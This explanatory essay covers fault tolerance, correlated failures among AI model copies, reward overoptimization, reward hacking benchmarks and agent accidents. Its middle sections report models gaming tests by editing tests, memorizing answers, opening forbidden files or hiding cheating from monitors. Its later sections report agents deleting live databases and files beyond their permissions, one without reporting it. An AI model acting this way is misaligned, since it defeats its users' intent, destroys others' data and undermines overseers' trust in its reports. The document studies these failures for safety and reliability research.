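Machines that stop are easier to tolerate than machines with Byzantine faults. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers both in systems where limits on message delays and on the machines' relative speeds exist but nobody knows them in advance, so a stopped machine may look like a slow one. The paper proves that, when the limit on message delays is unknown, a system needs 2*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* that stop, and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* with Byzantine faults, even if the machines sign their messages.

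The extra *f* machines are necessary because any two groups that could each make a decision must share a working machine. A system of *n* machines must be able to decide once *n* − *f* have answered, since the rest may have stopped. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. If failed machines only stop, one shared machine is enough to keep the groups from reaching different decisions, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. But if failed machines can give each group a different answer, the groups must share more than *f* machines, so that at least one of them works. Then *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

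To tolerate one failure, an engineer needs three machines if a failed machine can only stop, and four if it can do anything. Four machines are enough whether the failure is a blunder or an attack. Tolerating arbitrary failures can also require many more messages. With three traitors among ten generals, the last round of Lamport and colleagues' unsigned algorithm alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Lamport and colleagues consider such heavy requirements inherent, and write that the only way to reduce them is to make assumptions about the type of failure.

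Designers have to distinguish accidents from attacks when choosing a signature scheme. A broken machine is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by luck, so simple arithmetic with a secret number is enough protection. If a malicious person is operating the machine, the designer needs proper cryptography.

The Byzantine model assumes that at most *f* of 3*f* + 1 machines are faulty, which may not hold when every machine's owner has a motive to cheat. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a service in which students in a dormitory back up one another's files. Any student could save disk space by quietly deleting the others' files. If selfishness counts as a fault, every machine may be faulty. But a model that allows only for selfishness may fail because of a single broken machine.

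Aiyer and colleagues therefore distinguish Byzantine machines from *rational* ones, which break the rules only when they benefit, and *altruistic* ones, which follow the rules even when they would benefit from breaking them. Their system tolerates any number of rational machines and doesn't rely on altruistic ones, but at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* machines may be Byzantine. It gives rational machines an incentive to cooperate, for instance by imposing extra work on those that respond late.

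This model assumes the worst case for the internal workings of a few machines and a fixed, known goal for the rest. Machines with an unexpected goal and selfish machines that collude both count as Byzantine. The model is therefore useful only if the designer knows most of the machines' goals, and developers of AI agents are often unsure of their agents' goals.

### The limit on how many machines fail

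All these guarantees depend on at most *f* machines failing in ways that incentives can't prevent, which the algorithms don't ensure. Suppose each of four machines has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more machines fail is about 0.06%. If the machines always fail together, it is 1%, so the four are no more reliable than one. An engineer who allows for Byzantine faults doesn't have to assume anything about how a machine fails, but still relies heavily on assumptions about how failures are related.

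Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption for software. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a trusted program's.

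The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated that the number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently.

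About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that this angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since in a preliminary analysis every one of them turned up at both.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, because they had tested one small application and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental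 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

### Many copies of one AI model

With AI coding agents, N-version programming takes little human effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems, there were 158 in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes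 through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The maximum fell from 10,469 to 419, but the 95th percentile barely changed, from 429 to 419. Voting removes a mistake only if no other program in the group shares it.

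Language models share mistakes on other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

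*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on the definition of independence. If some questions are harder than others, two models will tend to fail on the same ones even if neither has influenced the other. This is a good reason not to infer too much about why models agree. But it doesn't make voting any safer because, as Knight and Leveson pointed out, the reason programs fail on the same input makes no difference in operation.

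Copies of a single AI model have the same parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail, and all of them will have any wrong goal that training produced. Copies can still behave differently if they receive different inputs or if their outputs involve chance, and voting can remove errors that vary between copies. But if 100 copies share a fault, all 100 machines are faulty, however many faulty machines the designer planned to tolerate.

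The same problem arises when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. Choosing a checker from another company may help, but their finding about accurate models suggests that this will help less as models improve. A designer setting *f* should therefore count independent sources of failure instead of machines, because 100 copies of one model may have only one such source.

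## Do weaker AI systems exploit flawed objectives less?

People who treat a perfect optimizer as the worst case usually assume that weaker systems exploit flaws in their objectives less. Researchers have tested this assumption by optimizing harder and harder against a single flawed score and by comparing AI systems of different ability.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a government judges schools by exam results, the schools may at first teach better, because good teaching raises results. Later they may raise results further by dropping everything that isn't on the exam. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the stage at which pushing a proxy objective higher makes the true objective worse.

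Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often improve a language model with a *reward model*, a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They then used its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies.

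They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the true score. *Best-of-n sampling* generates *n* answers from the language model and selects the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means stronger optimization against the proxy. They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

To measure how far optimization had moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If *d* is its square root and *R* is the gain in true score over the original model, their results fit these formulas:

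Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and can vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. For best-of-n sampling, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25:

| *d* | Number of answers (*n*) | Gain in true score (*R*) |
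|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | −1.25 |

The true score peaks at about 150 answers. At 24 million, the winning answer is on average no better than the model's first answer, and beyond that it is worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The last two rows are outside the range they tested.

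On this curve an ideal optimizer is the worst case, because it keeps raising the proxy no matter how far the true score falls. But if designers stop the optimization at *d* = 2, the strongest optimization they allow is also the most useful. Quantilizers, covered in a later section, also limit how hard an agent optimizes.

A proxy can also overstate progress without doing any damage. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point on the proxy then adds half a point to the true score on average, so harder optimization always helps, though the true score rises less than the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so their proxies must have had some other flaw.

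They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same *d* for both, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same too. They found this counterintuitive because they might have expected the larger model to overoptimize faster. Only two sizes were compared, but the result suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily exploit a proxy more under the same pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so weaker models may even use crude exploits more.

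### Abrupt changes as agents improve

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied agents' ability by training agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards. They wrote these proxies for simulated tasks in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell abruptly at some size, a drop the researchers call a phase transition.

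In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models slowed the other cars slightly and merged. Larger models stopped before the merge and stayed there, so the many cars already on the motorway could keep their speed. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped car never finished its journey.

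Someone who tested only the smaller models would have had little warning of this, which is a good reason to ask what an optimizer stronger than the current one would do.

The other four proxies showed no such fall, so whether more ability brought more harm depended on the particular flaw. In Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger models flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so the proxy and true rewards rose together. Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

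### Language models that cheat on tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on long tasks, reports clear cases of reward hacking in commercial models. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function, though these tasks may also have been harder. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured the overall rates.

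In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short algorithmic problems. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

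Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate as a measure of how inclined a model is to cheat, but it counts only successful cheating. A model that tried to cheat on every task and always failed would have the same pass rate as one that never tried.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to reduce this problem by using eight settings in which cheating takes little skill. In one, an AI salesperson is short of its quota and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and one from after. The later model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A larger reasoning budget also tended to increase cheating slightly. But some of the earlier models made so little progress in the more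 complicated settings that they could not have cheated, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

Cheating can make ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

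To test whether more capable models cheat more, researchers must first decide how to score cheating. Counting it as success makes the models that cheat most look more capable, which could create a link between cheating and ability, while counting it as failure could hide one. When cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the model that cheated most was not clearly the most capable.

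### Weaker models that cheat because they are stuck

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found more cheating among weaker models. They gave eleven models difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a hack if it skipped the reasoning the problem was meant to test and took a shortcut instead, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns are derived from the paper's figures.

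| Model | Correct answers | Hacks | Hacks with a correct answer | Success rate of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 8.0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 46% |

GPT-4.1 took shortcuts almost three times as often as GPT-5.5 but got fewer than half as many correct answers from them. Which model exploits the scoring more therefore depends on whether we count attempts or successes.

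These are mild hacks, because the prompt had no instruction against guessing. The measurements are also rough, because the other language models that Ren and colleagues used as judges missed 39% of the hacks that human experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest solutions.

A simple model helps reconcile these findings with the others. Suppose an agent's only goal is to pass a test. Honest work succeeds with probability *h* and cheating succeeds with probability *c*, so the agent cheats if *c* is greater than *h*. Greater ability tends to raise both. A weak agent with *h* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3 cheats, while a strong one with *h* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9 works honestly. If a harder task lowers the strong agent's *h* to 0.2, it cheats too.

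In *ImpossibleBench*, *h* is always 0, so only *c* matters and we should expect more capable models to cheat more. This could also explain why studies disagree about whether models cheat more on easy or hard tasks. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on tasks that had been easy before they were made impossible, perhaps because an easy task is also easier to cheat on. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), in which agents can also solve tasks honestly, found more cheating on harder tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured less cheating in newer Anthropic reasoning models on a fixed set of problems, but could not rule out that these models cheat on harder tasks instead.

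The model does not explain why, even on problems they failed to solve cleanly, GPT-4.1 took shortcuts 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 24%. Differences in training probably also matter.

But the model shows how a weaker agent can exploit a flaw more than an ideal optimizer with the same goal. If the ideal optimizer is certain to pass honestly, it gains nothing by cheating, whereas a weak agent may have no other way to pass. This holds only if the score has a maximum. If the score rewards speed without limit, cheating may score higher than any honest solution, and some of o3's exploits tampered with how speed was measured.

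Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, also conclude that weaker models cheat more, but their evidence is less convincing. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, while a hidden set checked the features in combination. All the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. Some of the gap came from deliberate cheating, as when an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an honest programmer would also have a large gap if they could write each feature but couldn't make the features work together.

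### The ability to exploit and the tendency to

We can break down how often a system successfully exploits a flaw as follows:

P(exploits) = P(finds an exploit) × P(tries it, if found) × P(succeeds, if tried)

Exploiting a flawed objective takes both the ability to find an exploit and make it work, and the tendency to try it. A perfect optimizer of the proxy finds every exploit and uses one whenever that gives the highest score, but a real system can be capable of exploits it rarely tries, or inclined to try exploits it can rarely find or make work.

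*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows how a lack of ability can look like honesty. It tested models on a word game whose solution was hidden at six levels of difficulty, from an easily accessible file to an encrypted one deep in a maze of folders. Models cheated less as the file became harder to find. Two cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the higher levels, though they were presumably just as willing to cheat there.

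The tendency to exploit flawed objectives can also change while ability stays about the same. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks when the prompt was loosely worded, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop if the tests were flawed. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks. People can also have the ability without the tendency. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did, although a few found simpler methods, such as starting the clock late.

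Training also affects how often models exploit flawed objectives. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at more than 86% of the tasks and never cheated. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. OpenAI says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol.

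The claim that weaker systems exploit flaws less compares agents with the same goal. Newer models that cheat less after better training are not a counterexample, because the training may have changed their goal. Even an ideal optimizer would not cheat if it wanted to do the task as the user intended.

The newest comparisons show large differences between developers. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task. Each task contains a tempting shortcut that the instructions do not expressly forbid. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports cheating rates from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11% for the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found a file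 of another agent's designs and opened it after writing that looking at them would be wrong.

The security company Gray Swan published a separate comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. An earlier Astra scored 48.2% on *CheatBench*, but the tests differ, so the difference between its two rates does not measure progress. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates and does not infer any general effect of scale from them.

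A low rate may also mean that a model hides its cheating better. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in transcripts, the Claude models caught 86–89% of it on the algorithmic problems, but only 42–65% on the more complex software projects. METR writes that it might worry more about future models if they showed far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, because such models might have learned to evade detection.

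More capable systems generally seem better able to exploit a flawed objective, but their tendency to do so does not rise steadily with capability. In several recent tests, some of the most capable models exploited flaws least. Weaker systems therefore exploit flaws less when the exploits are hard to find or carry out, but they may well exploit them more when a shortcut is easy and doing the task as intended is hard.

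### Why less exploitation can mean more harm

Weaker systems may do more harm overall even if they exploit flawed objectives less, because exploitation is only one source of harm. Suppose that in every 100 tasks a weak agent exploits one flaw and makes ten mistakes, while a strong agent exploits five flaws and makes one mistake. If every incident does the same damage, the weak agent does nearly twice as much harm, with 11 incidents to the strong agent's 6.

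The comparison also depends on how many tasks people give each agent. If they trust the strong agent with ten times as many, it causes 60 units of harm while the weak one causes 11. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure as models grow more capable and people deploy them more widely.

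Exploits also differ in how much damage they do. Copying an answer from a file spoils a test score, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 (covered two sections later) harmed an outside organization. A few exploits by a capable system could easily do more harm than many by a weak one.

Failed exploits can also do damage, because an agent that edits files in search of a shortcut can break something even if it gains no points. METR found that many of o3's attempts at reward hacking failed, and in some runs o3 wrote code to read answers that did not exist.

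In one of Gray Swan's tests, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because the agent met its target in a way that defeated the purpose. An agent that deleted the file because it misread the name would have done the other team the same harm.

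## How do AI agents cause harm by blundering?

An agent's harmful action is a blunder if the agent wouldn't have taken it had it known the facts and reasoned correctly. For example, an agent blunders if it deletes another team's file because it misread the name, since the deletion doesn't serve its own goal, but not if it deletes the file to meet a storage target and doesn't care who was using it. We often have to guess which kind of case we're looking at, because we can't observe an agent's beliefs directly. In several recent accidents, though, the agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting.

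### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts, which Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the system, and wiped data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent could change the live system, and an instruction to wait for human approval didn't stop it. When questioned, it replied that it had panicked because its queries came back empty. The same model generated that explanation, so it may not give the real cause.

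Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who blogs as alexeyondata, gives a fuller account of another accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent ran Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a *state file* that lists which resources already exist. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

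Grigorev then copied an archive from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one and ran the command that destroys everything listed in it. That included the live platform for his online courses, with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. The agent had described this command as "cleaner and simpler" than the alternative, and Grigorev let it run because that seemed logical to him. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored the database 24 hours later. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on his new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for delegating destructive commands at all.

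Two months later, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided, without being asked, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the live volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

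At first, Crane had to use a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived at rental firms that couldn't see their bookings. Railway then recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token carried the widest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Users also had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion command sent directly to its servers took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to these commands. Tom's Hardware took the post as an admission that Railway was partly to blame.

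The PocketOS agent was resourceful as well as mistaken. A less capable agent might have given up when it lacked a credential, and its false belief would have done no harm. So the ability to find options, which people fear in an ideal optimizer, can also make a blunder worse.

Similar reports have appeared since. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI. Its count doesn't give a rate,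 because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and a single error spoils the task. It then completes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If each step instead has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

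Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability *s*:

*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 |

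Sinha and colleagues stress that this arithmetic, which people usually cite as bad news for AI agents, also makes small gains in accuracy valuable. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, the same average error rate can give a very different success rate. Suppose an agent starts 1% of its runs with a false belief that spoils all 100 steps, and makes no errors in the others. It still averages one error per run, but 99% of its runs succeed.

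The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches nine in ten of its errors before they matter, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. But some errors are irreversible, and trying to fix an error can also be dangerous. Grigorev's agent was cleaning up an earlier mistake when it destroyed the database, and Crane's was trying to fix a credential.

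### When one mistake leads to another

An early error can also make later ones more likely. If an agent's error rate is 1% per step until its first error and 10% afterwards, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%. But it makes an average of about 4.3 errors per run instead of 1.

Researchers have studied this problem in *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to copy an expert. Suppose a system learns to steer a car in a racing game by copying a good player. In situations that the player would reach, it chooses the wrong action with probability *ε*. One wrong turn may put the car on the grass, where the player never drove, so the system has no examples to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake could come at any of *T* steps and spoil up to *T* steps, so the expected number of errors is at most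 about

*T* × *ε* × *T* = *εT*².

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. With *ε* = 0.1%, the bound allows up to 10 errors in 100 steps, whereas independent errors would average 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, it allows an error at every step.

Errors need not grow this fast. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) notes that Ross and Bagnell also found a method whose errors can grow only in proportion to *T* under certain assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents another, called DAGGER, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, so the learner sees how to get off the grass. But *Toward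 the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, asking the expert is no better than plain copying, since advice about how to recover helps only where recovery is possible.

Sinha and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

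Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers to include more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it happens because models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more. Very large models handled 100 turns almost perfectly when all the earlier answers were right, but they still did worse when some were wrong.

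Qwen3 models that reason before they answer largely avoided the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trains them to succeed at a task rather than continue a text, or because they no longer see their earlier reasoning. Adding up numbers is much simpler than managing a database, although Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests. Abdelwahab, writing about agents on Railway, claims that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gives no measurements, but Grigorev's account fits his claim. When Grigorev's agent couldn't finish deleting the duplicates one way, it switched to a more destructive command.

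### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Agents quickly become less reliable as tasks get longer. In METR's original study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 59 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks that take 15 minutes or less.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains most of this gap with a simple model. He assumes a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be

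ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, which is less than a minute. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's tentative estimate of 11.3 hours would shrink to about 3.6 hours at 80% and ten minutes at 99%.

Ord suggests that the hazard rate is constant because long tasks have many steps that must all go right, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People in METR's data did better on long tasks than his model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so the model predicts a 6.25% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

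Ord later changed his mind about AI agents, concluding in 2026 that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Ruiqi Zhao, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). Zhao replies that METR's curves cannot show this. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 8 hours. The overall success rate is then 50% at 1.5 hours and 39% at 3 hours, instead of the 25% that Ord's original model predicts.

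Zhao gets around this by using repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling hazard rate, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. So it is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a real task goes on.

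A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. An agent that fails one task in five might stop and report that it is stuck, or it might delete the customer's files.

### Tests of reliability

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on the long-running job of operating a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind. A business is a good setting for studying blunders because, as *AutoVend* notes, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. For example, an agent that orders too much in January may still be short of money in March.

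Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 in airline customer service. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. If *q* is the share of runs that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2*q* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. (The next section covers error-incoherence, which also concerns variation between runs.)

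Their overall measure of reliability combines consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well it predicts its own failures. This measure rose only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers simulated faults in their tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. So some agents probably misread instructions that they could follow if they were worded differently.

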